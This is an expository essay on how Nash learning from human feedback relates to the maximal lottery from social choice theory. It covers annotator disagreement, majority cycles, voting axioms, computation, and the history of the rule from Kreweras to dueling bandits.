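# Maximal lotteries and the social-choice properties of Nash-equilibrium preference alignment

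## Annotators who disagree, and the two ways of learning from them

Preference alignment is the stage of training that uses people's judgments to shape how a language model answers. A model that has only learned to continue text from the internet may write repetitive or harmful responses. Its developers therefore show people (the annotators) two responses to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model towards the kind they chose. Most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns these choices into a score for every response and trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a newer method from Google DeepMind, skips the score and trains the model to produce responses that annotators would prefer to those of rival models.

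If we ignore a penalty term that engineers add, the best strategy in that contest for a single prompt is the maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, had proved a good deal about this rule before anyone trained a language model with it. Their theorems are relevant to what NLHF does when annotators disagree, which they often do.

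### How people compare responses

In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses, four annotators pick the better response in each pair or call a tie, and mark whether the difference is large or slight. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the difference between two responses' scores serves as the comparison. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in both datasets. They left out the pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, and still found annotators preferring opposite responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

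They then read samples of these disagreements to find their causes. Errors in the responses played a part in some, but more than three quarters involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. When a prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model response ran to 356 words and another to 53, and annotators disagreed about which was better, though neither side was wrong. Other disagreements are about more than length. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found widely varying preferences within every country. In their example, a user writes about struggling with a loss, and some people want a reply that affirms their faith while others want a secular one.

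Some of the disagreement comes from annotators who contradict themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes ten annotators who repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same side only 68% of the time, though over just 75 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Voting theory usually assumes that each person has one fixed ranking of the options, which is a fairly strong idealization for annotators.

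Standard training treats this disagreement as noise around a right answer. Developers often keep only the majority's label for each pair, or pool everyone's labels and fit one score to them. This is sensible if the annotators share a standard and sometimes slip. If they want different things, fitting the score becomes a form of preference aggregation, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. It is then a vote in which some annotators' preferences win over others', under a rule that nobody chose on purpose.

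### Profiles, margins and cycles

We can treat annotators' disagreement as a vote on a finite list of candidate responses to one prompt. The *preference profile* is the list of all annotators' rankings of those candidates or, equivalently for the rules discussed here, the share of annotators who hold each ranking. The *majority margin* M(a,b) is the share of annotators who prefer response a to response b minus the share who prefer b to a. If 60% prefer a and 40% prefer b, then M(a,b) is 0.2 and M(b,a) is −0.2. A *Condorcet winner* is a response that a majority prefers to each other response in head-to-head comparisons.

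A Condorcet winner need not exist, even when every annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose there are three possible replies to the necklace question: a long guide, a short answer, and a question back to the user about the person who will get the gift. Three annotators rank them like this:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Guide | Short answer | Question |
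| Middle | Short answer | Question | Guide |
| Worst | Question | Guide | Short answer |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer the guide to the short answer. Annotators 1 and 2 prefer the short answer to the question. Annotators 2 and 3 prefer the question to the guide. Each majority has a margin of 1/3, and together they form a *majority cycle*. Whichever reply the model gives, two of the three annotators would have preferred the same other reply.

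This is a problem for any method that gives each response a single score. If the guide scores above the short answer and the short answer above the question, then the guide must score above the question, but two out of three annotators prefer the question to the guide. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair ties, a score that agrees with the majority on every pair exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

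### Learning a score: RLHF

RLHF starts by fitting a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a score r(x,y). This is usually a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that an annotator will prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one is a point higher, that response has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the network to minimize the sum of −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one) over all comparisons, which makes the recorded choices as likely as possible under the model.

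The next step trains the language model against these scores. Researchers call the model a *policy*, written π, because for every prompt it assigns a probability to each possible response. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model before preference training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The weight τ sets the strength of the penalty.

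With full freedom to choose probabilities, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales so that the total is one. A small τ makes this drastic. Take two responses that the reference policy finds equally likely, with scores one point apart. At τ = 0.1 the higher one becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. A modest lead among the annotators can therefore end up as near certainty in the model. (Which response gets the lead when annotators disagree depends on yet another old voting rule, the Borda count.)

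### Learning a contest: NLHF

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response to the second. Because the preference model doesn't have to put responses on a single scale, it can represent a cycle. In the necklace example, it would learn a probability of 2/3 for each of the three comparisons.

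There is then no score to maximize, so the training needs a different target. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a random annotator prefers a response from policy π to a response from policy π′. NLHF looks for the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This is a game, and rock-paper-scissors is the easiest way to see the idea. Rock-paper-scissors is *zero-sum*, since one player's win is the other's loss, and *symmetric*, since both players have the same options and swapping seats swaps the payoffs. A player who always picks rock uses a *pure strategy* and loses to paper every time. A *mixed strategy* gives each option a probability. Playing rock half the time and the other two a quarter each is still exploitable, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Only playing each option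 a third of the time leaves an opponent nothing to exploit. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every zero-sum game with finitely many options has a Nash equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

In NLHF the options are responses and the players are policies. The two players' payoffs add up to one. Subtracting a half from each and doubling the result turns them into majority margins, which add up to zero, and leaves each player's best strategy unchanged. The necklace example then becomes rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1/3 for a win and -1/3 for a loss. At equilibrium the model gives the guide, the short answer and the question equally often.

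Munos and colleagues use a similar cycle to show how the two methods differ. Each of their three groups of annotators cares about only one pair of responses and is indifferent about the rest. If one group makes up about 30% of the population and the other two about 35% each, the first response gets the top score, and RLHF without a penalty gives that response every time. If the small group grows to 36% and the others shrink to 32% each, RLHF gives the second response every time. The equilibrium policy barely changes, with its probabilities going from roughly 35, 35 and 30% to 32, 32 and 36%. For a matter of taste, this small shift seems clearly better than a complete switch, but it is less obviously attractive when one of the responses is false.

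Nobody can list every possible response and solve the game exactly, so NLHF approximates the equilibrium by training. In the Nash-MD algorithm, the current model generates one response, and a blend of the current model and the reference policy generates another. The preference model compares the two, and the result serves as the reward. In practice the game also includes a KL penalty with weight τ for both players, and this penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. In a test on text summaries, with another language model as judge, the best Nash-MD version beat an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons, while a version that trained only against itself won 49%. Munos and colleagues did little tuning and present the test as an illustration of the method, so it doesn't establish whether Nash-MD works better than RLHF.

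### Axioms, lotteries and a benchmark

It matters which voting rule a training method follows, because reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a profile of 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each put a different option first. The votes alone don't determine which outcome is right, so social choice theorists argue about the rules' general properties instead.

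Social choice theorists use the word *axiom* for a property that a rule must satisfy on every possible profile of voter rankings. Anonymity requires that the result not depend on which voter holds which ranking. Neutrality requires that the rule treat all options alike. Condorcet-consistency requires that a Condorcet winner win whenever there is one. Axioms that seem mild individually can be impossible to satisfy together. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the most famous case in the 1950s. If a rule turns every profile over three or more options into a collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options based only on how voters rank those two, then one voter dictates the result.

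A rule that must name a single winner cannot satisfy even anonymity and neutrality together. In *Rolling the Dice*, Brandt (2017) gives the example of two people who disagree about two options. Any fixed choice favours a person or an option, but a coin toss favours neither. Probabilistic voting rules generalise the coin toss by returning a *lottery*, a probability distribution over the options.

A language model usually samples its responses, so its policy for one prompt is already a lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, accordingly describe the trained model as a probabilistic social choice function, a map from profiles to lotteries. The common objection to voting by lot is also somewhat weaker here. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, concede that many would see a lottery for the US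 presidency as a failure of democracy, but find chance easier to accept when a group makes the same sort of choice repeatedly. A chatbot that meets similar prompts every day is much closer to the repeated case, although each user still sees only one reply.

The benchmark for probabilistic rules is *random dictatorship*, which picks one annotator uniformly at random and returns that annotator's favourite response. A response's probability is then the share of annotators who rank it first. The rule is hard to call unfair, and no annotator gains by misreporting their preferences. On the necklace profile, it gives each response probability 1/3, as the Nash equilibrium does. But if there are only two responses, and two annotators prefer a while one prefers b, random dictatorship returns a with probability 2/3, while the equilibrium policy always returns a. Brandt calculates that an annotator gets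 their preferred response with average probability 5/9 under random dictatorship and 2/3 under majority rule. Majority rule achieves the higher average by never returning b, so the annotator who prefers b never gets it.

Random dictatorship also depends on information that majority margins do not contain. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair ties, and random dictatorship never returns b because it is nobody's favourite. If instead half rank them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b, every pair still ties, but random dictatorship returns b half the time. A preference model that learned only the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair could not distinguish these two populations.

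## The maximal lottery, and why the Nash policy is one

Majority margins are all that the maximal lottery needs. To define it, we extend head-to-head comparison from single responses to lotteries. Draw a response a from lottery p and a response b from lottery q, look up the margin M(a,b), and average over all possible draws. This average is the *expected majority margin* of p against q. A lottery p is *maximal* if its expected majority margin is at least zero against every lottery:

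$$\sum_{a,b} p(a)\,q(b)\,M(a,b)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every lottery } q.$$

*Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* (Brandt, 2022) describes a maximal lottery as a randomized Condorcet winner. To check whether a lottery is maximal, it's enough to compare it with each single response, because the expected margin against a mixture is an average of the margins against its parts. With three candidate responses, there are three inequalities to check.

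A Condorcet winner may not exist, but a maximal lottery always does. The proof is short. Write pᵀMq for the sum above, and let V be the highest expected margin that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, V is also the lowest ceiling that the opponent can impose. But the two players are in the same position with the signs reversed, since M(b,a) = −M(a,b), so the lowest ceiling must be −V:

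$$V=\max_p\min_q p^{\top}Mq=\min_q\max_p p^{\top}Mq=-\max_q\min_p q^{\top}Mp=-V.$$

The game's value equals its own negative, so it is zero. Some lottery therefore guarantees an expected margin of at least zero, and that lottery is maximal.

### Twelve annotators and a cycle

In the necklace example all three margins were equal, which hides how the rule works. A 2022 talk by Brandt, *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, has a less even example with twelve voters, who can serve as our annotators:

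| | 4 annotators | 3 annotators | 5 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c |
| Middle | b | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b |

Nine of the twelve prefer a to b, seven prefer b to c, and eight prefer c to a. The margins are M(a,b) = 1/2, M(b,c) = 1/6 and M(c,a) = 1/3, so the majority preferences again form a cycle. The maximal lottery gives a probability 1/6, b probability 1/3 and c probability 1/2. Against an opponent who always returns a, this lottery loses 1/2 when it draws b and gains 1/3 when it draws c, so its expected payoff is −1/6 + 1/6 = 0. Its expected payoffs against b and c are also zero.

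These probabilities are the three margins in a different order, and the same is true for any cycle in which a beats b by x, b beats c by y, and c beats a by z. A maximal lottery p must use all three responses. If it left out a but sometimes returned c, an opponent that always returned b would beat it. It would therefore have to return b every time, and then it would lose to a. The same argument works for leaving out b or c.

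Next, p must have an expected margin of exactly zero against each response. None of the three margins can be negative, and their average, weighted by p itself, is the margin of p against p, which is zero. An opponent returning a therefore gives −x·p(b) + z·p(c) = 0, and one returning b gives x·p(a) − y·p(c) = 0. The solution is

$$p(a)=\frac{y}{x+y+z},\qquad p(b)=\frac{z}{x+y+z},\qquad p(c)=\frac{x}{x+y+z}.$$

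Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the *other two*. This can look odd compared with random dictatorship, which would give a, b and c probabilities of 1/3, 1/4 and 5/12. Response b has the fewest first choices, but the maximal lottery selects it twice as often as a.

A response's probability can even rise when it loses a supporter. Suppose one of the four annotators in the first column changes their mind and moves b above a. M(a,b) falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the other margins stay the same, so the lottery becomes 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, and the probability of a rises from 1/6 to 1/5. This happens because c protects the lottery against an opponent who returns a. Once a wins less against b, less of c is needed, and the probabilities of both a and b rise. Brandt notes that the rule does guarantee something weaker, that when a response does better against a rival, its probability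 relative to that rival's never falls. Here the ratio of a to b stays at one to two.

### From margins to the Nash policy

NLHF uses probabilities of winning where the maximal lottery uses margins. Munos and colleagues assume that the preference model satisfies P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y), so

$$M(y,y')=P(y\succ y')-P(y'\succ y)=2P(y\succ y')-1.$$

For responses drawn from two policies π and π′, the expected margin of π against π′ is likewise 2P(π ≻ π′) − 1. This rescaling keeps payoffs in the same order, so for one prompt and without a penalty, the policies that solve NLHF's problem are exactly the maximal lotteries.

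On NLHF's probability scale, the policy is guaranteed to win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival policy. The average is taken over the responses the policies might produce, so a particular response can still lose to another. In a cycle, every response loses to some other response.

The identity fails with the KL penalty because the penalty gives the game a different kind of equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a *quantal response equilibrium*.

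An easy mistake when implementing this is to record a response compared with itself as a loss (P = 0) instead of a tie (P = 1/2). If there are two responses, a and b, and 60% of annotators prefer a, this mistake makes the policy that solves the max-min problem return a only 40% of the time, when it should always return a.

### Indifferent annotators

Annotators sometimes have no preference between two responses, a and b, and then the shares preferring each one no longer add up to one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the equivalence for this case by counting half of the indifferent annotators for each response. The payoff of a against b becomes the share who prefer a plus half the share who are indifferent. The halves cancel when the payoff of b against a is subtracted, so the margin is still the share who prefer a minus the share who prefer b.

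Many datasets record only which response the annotator picked, not whether the annotator was indifferent. A corollary shows that if indifferent annotators are equally likely to pick either response, the recorded choices give the right payoffs, so solving the NLHF problem still yields a maximal lottery.

This assumption can change which response the policy returns. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer a, 30% prefer b, and 30% don't care. If the last group flips a fair coin, a wins 55% of the recorded comparisons and the policy always returns a. If they always pick the longer response and b is longer, b wins 60% and the policy always returns b. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest randomizing the order in which the two responses appear. This corrects for indifferent annotators who pick whichever response comes first, but not for those who pick the longer one.

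Discarding ties instead of counting them as halves is not safe, because it can change the lottery. In the three-group cycle from Munos and colleagues, only one group has a preference on each pair of responses, and the other two are indifferent. With ties counted as halves, the margins equal the group sizes, and the three-cycle formula gives the probabilities that Munos and colleagues report. If a developer discards the ties, all three margins become 1 because everyone who remains on each pair agrees. The lottery then gives each response a probability of one third, regardless of the group sizes.

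An exact tie between responses can also leave the lottery undetermined. If half the annotators prefer a and half prefer b, every lottery over the two is maximal. Such ties are rare, and Brandl and colleagues point out that they cannot happen when an odd number of annotators all have strict preferences.

### One comparison per annotator, one game per prompt

Because the definition uses only margins, nobody has to rank all the candidates. Social choice theorists call rules that depend only on margins C2 rules, and Halpern and colleagues note that most of the alignment methods in their survey also take only pairwise shares as input. If we pick an annotator and a pair at random, the annotator's answer is an unbiased sample of the share for that pair. One comparison from each annotator can be enough if there are many annotators and their opinions don't affect which pairs they see. But each pair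 still needs answers, and a hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs, so in practice the preference model has to estimate most of the shares from similar comparisons.

Brandl and colleagues observe that the maximal lottery makes sense even if individual preferences are incomplete or cyclic. Assuming that each annotator has one fixed ranking is therefore less of a problem here than for many voting rules, although margins computed from careless answers still reflect that carelessness.

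The argument so far covers a single prompt, but NLHF's payoff is an average over all prompts. Munos and colleagues assume that every prompt has positive probability. If the policy can also choose its response probabilities freely for each prompt, the game splits into a separate game for each prompt. Suppose the equilibrium policy's lottery for some prompt were not maximal. An opponent could use a lottery that beats it on that prompt and copy the policy on all the others, where the expected margin would be zero. The opponent would then win overall, which cannot happen at equilibrium. Conversely, a policy with a maximal lottery for every prompt cannot lose on any of them, so it cannot lose on average.

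A language model can't choose its policy for each prompt independently, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common and a model must use the same style for both. On the first prompt 90% of annotators prefer a formal style, and on the second only 40% do. The margins are 0.8 and −0.2, which average to 0.3, so the best policy is to answer both prompts formally, even though most annotators prefer otherwise on the second. A large model can tell prompts apart much better than this, so treating prompts separately is probably a good approximation when they are clearly different and a worse one when they look alike.

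### What the rule assumes about annotators

A margin compares two responses, but a policy is a lottery over responses, and annotators don't compare lotteries. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) studies an assumption that extends preferences over responses to preferences over lotteries. An annotator with a *pairwise-comparison preference* prefers lottery p to lottery q if a draw from p is more likely to be the better of the two than a draw from q.

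The majority margin M(a,b) is the average of the annotators' scores, where an annotator scores 1 if they prefer a, −1 if they prefer b and 0 if they are indifferent. Suppose one response is drawn from each of the lotteries p and q, and one annotator is chosen at random. The expected majority margin of p against q is the probability that the annotator prefers p's response minus the probability that they prefer q's. NLHF's payoff is the outcome of this same comparison.

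Two lotteries can tie on average even when most annotators prefer one of them. Seven of the twelve annotators, for example, would rather get b every time than the maximal lottery. Four of them rank the responses a, b, c, so the lottery gives them something better than b with probability 1/6 and something worse with probability 1/2. The other three like b best. The lottery still ties with b on average because the remaining five annotators rank b last. For them, the probabilities of getting something better and something worse differ by 2/3, twice as much as for the group of four.

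Pairwise-comparison preferences also don't reflect how much better or worse one response is than another. Suppose an annotator ranks a detailed correct answer first, a brief correct answer second, and a false one last. Under the assumption, this person prefers a two-thirds chance of the detailed answer and a one-third chance of the false one to a guaranteed brief correct answer. I doubt many people would want this tradeoff from a chatbot that gives medical advice, but it seems fairly harmless for choices between a long and a short gift guide.

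These preferences can also be cyclic, even for someone with a consistent ranking. Suppose an annotator ranks four responses a, b, c, d from best to worst. They prefer c for certain to a lottery with 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d, prefer that lottery to one with 3/5 on b and 2/5 on d, and prefer the second lottery to c. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people did show such patterns, and argue that cycles do no harm as long as a best lottery exists. They also have a strong reason to assume preferences of this kind. If a rule is to treat all people equally and satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions for lotteries, then, given enough options and a sufficiently varied range of preferences, individual preferences must take this form and the collective preference must follow the expected majority margin. Escaping Arrow's impossibility this way means giving up the requirement that individual and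 collective preferences over lotteries be transitive.

### Computing the lottery

For a short list of responses, finding a maximal lottery is a *linear program*, a standard type of optimization problem. The unknowns are the probabilities p(a) and a number v, and the task is to

$$\text{maximize } v\ \text{ subject to }\ \sum_a p(a)M(a,b)\ge v\ \text{ for every } b,\quad \sum_a p(a)=1,\quad p(a)\ge 0.$$

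The existence proof shows that the best v is always zero. Software solves such problems in time that grows polynomially with the number of responses, but language models have too many possible responses for this to be practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens.

Self-play doesn't need the list. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' version, the model samples several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is its average probability of beating the others. A reinforcement-learning step makes the successful responses more likely, and the process repeats. In a cycle, the current model may keep changing, because when it mostly returns a, the reward favours whatever beats a, and so on. The algorithm therefore outputs the average of all the policies from training. In their small experiments on colour preferences, the trained model came close to the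 maximal lottery. Storing every past policy takes a lot of storage for a large model. Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the last policy converges, though to the equilibrium of the game with a penalty.

*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a much simpler procedure that needs no computer. It starts with an urn of balls, each labelled with a response. In every round, a random annotator draws two balls and says which response they prefer. That response wins the round, and the annotator relabels the losing ball to match the winner and returns both to the urn. Occasionally, a randomly drawn ball gets a random label instead. Without these "mutations", every ball would eventually have the same label by chance.

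To see why this works, let p(a) be the share of balls labelled a. Leaving mutations aside, the expected change in the number of a-balls in a round is

$$2\,p(a)\sum_b M(a,b)\,p(b).$$

The sum is the expected margin of a against the urn. A response's share grows if it does well against the current mix and shrinks if it does badly. For the twelve annotators, the change is zero for all three responses when the shares are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Brandl and Brandt prove that if mutations are rare enough, and the urn is large enough for that mutation rate, the mix stays arbitrarily close to a maximal lottery in almost all rounds. The distribution of winners also converges to a lottery close to a maximal one.

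In one simulation with 900 voters, an urn of 50 balls and a Condorcet winner, at least 45 balls carried the winner's label from round 177 onwards, except in three rounds. By round 177, only 160 voters had answered a question. The number of voters doesn't affect the process, so nine million voters with the same mix of preferences could have produced the same run. The process is slower when majority preferences form a cycle, and the simulation of an evenly balanced cycle used 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds. Over a limited number of rounds, the urn can pick bad responses fairly often.

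Relabelling makes this a maximal lottery. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each label and nobody relabels a ball, the winners instead follow a lottery proportional to Borda scores. A response then does well by beating the original mix of alternatives, regardless of how it fares against other successful responses.

*EGGROLL-IPO* (Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar contrast to training. It proposes that a population train one shared model by contributing its own computers and preferences. Ordinary gradient training makes this hard because the machines must exchange large amounts of data. The optimizer EGGROLL instead uses an *evolution strategy*, which tries random changes to the model's weights and moves towards those that score well, so each machine sends back only a single number. Lamerton and colleagues argue that if this number is +1 for a preferred response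 and −1 for a rejected one, training results in Borda scoring. They replace it with the loss from online IPO (identity preference optimization), a method that learns from comparisons between the current model's own responses. Munos and colleagues had already noted that online IPO approximates the Nash equilibrium through self-play.

In three controlled experiments, including one with cyclic preferences, the new version did better than the +1/−1 version. Both used EGGROLL, so the experiments compare the losses but don't show whether the approach can match ordinary training. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) proves that EGGROLL's average update is a distorted version of the gradient and can push a model away from a nearby optimum. Training may therefore not settle at the maximal lottery even when the loss targets it.

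## One rule found many times, from Kreweras to language models

Economists, political scientists, mathematicians and computer scientists have all come up with the maximal lottery, some without knowing it already existed. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras was the first, in a seven-page paper from 1965.

In 1969 the economist Richard Zeckhauser examined the related idea of letting voters choose between lotteries by majority vote. Majority preferences between lotteries can be cyclic, just as they can between single options. Even a maximal lottery can lose such a vote, as it does to b among the twelve annotators. Brandl and colleagues observe that this problem disappears if we compare lotteries by their expected majority margin instead. This leads directly to the definition that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published in 1984.

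Fishburn named the rule and developed most of its early theory. Brandl and colleagues call his proposal independent of Kreweras's, but he knew of the earlier paper by the time he published. Rivest and Shen (2010), in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, note that he cites Kreweras as the first to mention such lotteries. Some of the mathematics predates Kreweras. To show that a candidate can lose probability by gaining a supporter, Rivest and Shen refer to the equilibrium of a three-way cycle and cite a 1945 game theory paper by Irving Kaplansky.

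### Counting majorities or counting people

Most of the early versions differ from NLHF in ignoring the size of a majority. The payoff for a against b is 1 if a majority prefers a, −1 if a majority prefers b, and 0 if they tie. Brandl and colleagues list Kreweras among those who used this *sign version*, along with the political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover (1992), the economists Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton (1993), and the mathematicians David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan (1995). Rivest and Shen used the margin itself, as NLHF does.

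Fishburn's definition covers both because it allows the payoff to be f(M(a,b)) for any *odd* function f, meaning that f(−t) = −f(t). This condition keeps the game symmetric and zero-sum, which is all the existence proof requires. If f also keeps positive margins positive, the formula for a three-way cycle still works with each margin replaced by its transformed value.

For the twelve annotators, the sign version turns all three margins (1/2, 1/6 and 1/3) into 1, so each response gets the same probability. Cubing the margins, which Fishburn's definition also allows, exaggerates the differences between them:

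| Payoff | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the margin | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Margin itself | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Cube of the margin | 1/36 | 2/9 | 3/4 |

Each version's lottery can lose under the other version's criterion. Against the equal lottery, an opponent who always returns a wins and loses the majority vote equally often. But a beats b by more than it loses to c, so a randomly chosen annotator is slightly more likely to prefer the opponent's response. The lottery in the middle row prevents this, but it draws c half the time, and seven of the twelve annotators prefer b to c. An opponent who always returns b therefore wins the majority vote half the time and loses it one time in six.

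The sign version seems natural when all that matters is which side has the majority, as in an election, but the size of the margin matters if every annotator's preference should count. Brandl and colleagues also show that only the version that uses the margin itself satisfies both an axiom about merged electorates and one about groups of similar responses.

NLHF follows this version only if its preference model learns the full shares, which depends on how developers prepare the labels. If a very large panel compares each pair but the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the preference model learns a probability close to 0 or 1 for every pair, and the policy follows the sign version.

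Small panels have much less effect. If three randomly drawn annotators judge each pair, a response that 75% of people prefer wins the panel's vote about 84% of the time, so its margin rises from 0.5 to 0.69. Such a panel turns any margin t into (3t − t³)/2, which is another odd function. If the twelve annotators stand for a large population, the resulting lottery gives a, b and c about 17%, 34% and 49%, compared with 17%, 33% and 50% with the full shares.

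### Parties, flats and voting systems

The rediscoveries also differ in who plays the game. For Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton, the players are two political parties choosing platforms. A party that cares only about winning plays the sign version, which they proved in 1993 has exactly one equilibrium if no pair of platforms ties. In 1994 they studied the version in which the payoff is the margin of victory, which suits a party that wants as many votes as possible. They proved in 1997 that this version also has a unique equilibrium if the number of voters is odd and all have strict preferences. Economists have since studied the equilibrium's support under the names *bipartisan set* and *essential set*.

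Computer scientists found the rule again when they tried to allocate things fairly. Suppose three people must each get one of three flats, and all rank the flats in the same order. Whatever the allocation, we can give the best flat to the person who has the second-best, the second-best to the person who has the worst, and the worst to the person who had the best. Two people gain and one loses, so every allocation loses a majority vote to some other allocation. If we instead draw an allocation at random, with equal probabilities, each person has a one-third chance of each flat, and no alternative has a positive expected margin against this lottery. Kavitha and coauthors (2011) call such lotteries *popular mixed matchings*. They are maximal lotteries in which each option is a complete allocation, and people are indifferent between allocations that give them the same flat.

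In Rivest and Shen's version, which they call the GT method (for "game theory"), the players are voting systems. Two systems each pick a winner from the same ballots, and each scores one point for every voter who prefers its winner to the other's. They call a system optimal if, for any set of ballots, no other system outscores it on average. The GT method is optimal almost by definition, since this contest is the margin game.

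To see how much this matters, they simulated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters, all placed at random on a sphere, and assumed that voters prefer closer candidates. The share of voters who preferred the GT winner to the plurality winner, the candidate with the most first choices, was about 3 percentage points larger than the share with the opposite preference. The GT winner's lead was 1.4 points over the winner of instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. It was less than 0.01 points over the winner of the Schulze method, a deterministic rule that always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one.

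"Optimal" here means that a maximal lottery never loses on average. It also gains nothing against an opponent that picks any candidate in its support. Rivest and Shen also tested a deterministic variant, GTD, which always elects the candidate with the highest probability in the lottery. GTD did better than the lottery against all five of the other systems. But it lacks the lottery's guarantee, because when majorities are cyclic, some other candidate beats whichever one it picks.

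The rule also has a following outside academic journals. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) reports that it became popular in France as the *scrutin de Condorcet randomisé*, or randomized Condorcet vote.

### From search engines to language models

Machine learning researchers came to the rule through search engines. A search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods and see which method's results the user clicks. The clicks show which ranking the user liked better but don't give either one an absolute score. In the general problem, called *dueling bandits*, a learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best. Most earlier algorithms assumed that one action beats all the others. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) dropped this assumption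 and looked for a randomized choice that beats or ties every alternative. The paper called this choice a *von Neumann winner* and presented it as a new concept.

It is the maximal lottery, with the margin itself as the payoff. Dudík and colleagues do not cite Kreweras, Fishburn, or Rivest and Shen, although Rivest and Shen had thanked Robert Schapire, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, for feedback on their own paper.

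Dudík and colleagues did add something that language models need, which is *context*. In their setting, the learner sees some information x, such as a search query, before choosing an action. A policy π assigns an action π(x) to every context. They treat each whole policy as a single option and define the margin between policies π and ρ as

$$M(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[M_x(\pi(x),\rho(x))\big],$$

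where Mₓ is the margin between two actions in context x. If we read "prompt" for "context" and "response" for "action", this is NLHF's average over prompts. The von Neumann winner is then a lottery over policies.

They also showed how to approximate this lottery from observed duels, without knowing the margins in advance. One approach runs two copies of a learning algorithm against each other. Two of their algorithms need data, time and memory that grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies, if they can use another program to solve classification problems.

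Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, brought the von Neumann winner into the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their setting, people compare *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions (in a simple case, a prompt followed by a response). They define the winner by the same max-min problem that NLHF later used, without the KL penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits them with being the first to consider this learning problem, but Wang and colleagues point out that Chen and coauthors had already given an algorithm for the same target in 2022. That earlier paper assumes a Condorcet winner but allows it to be a randomized policy, so the assumption always holds.

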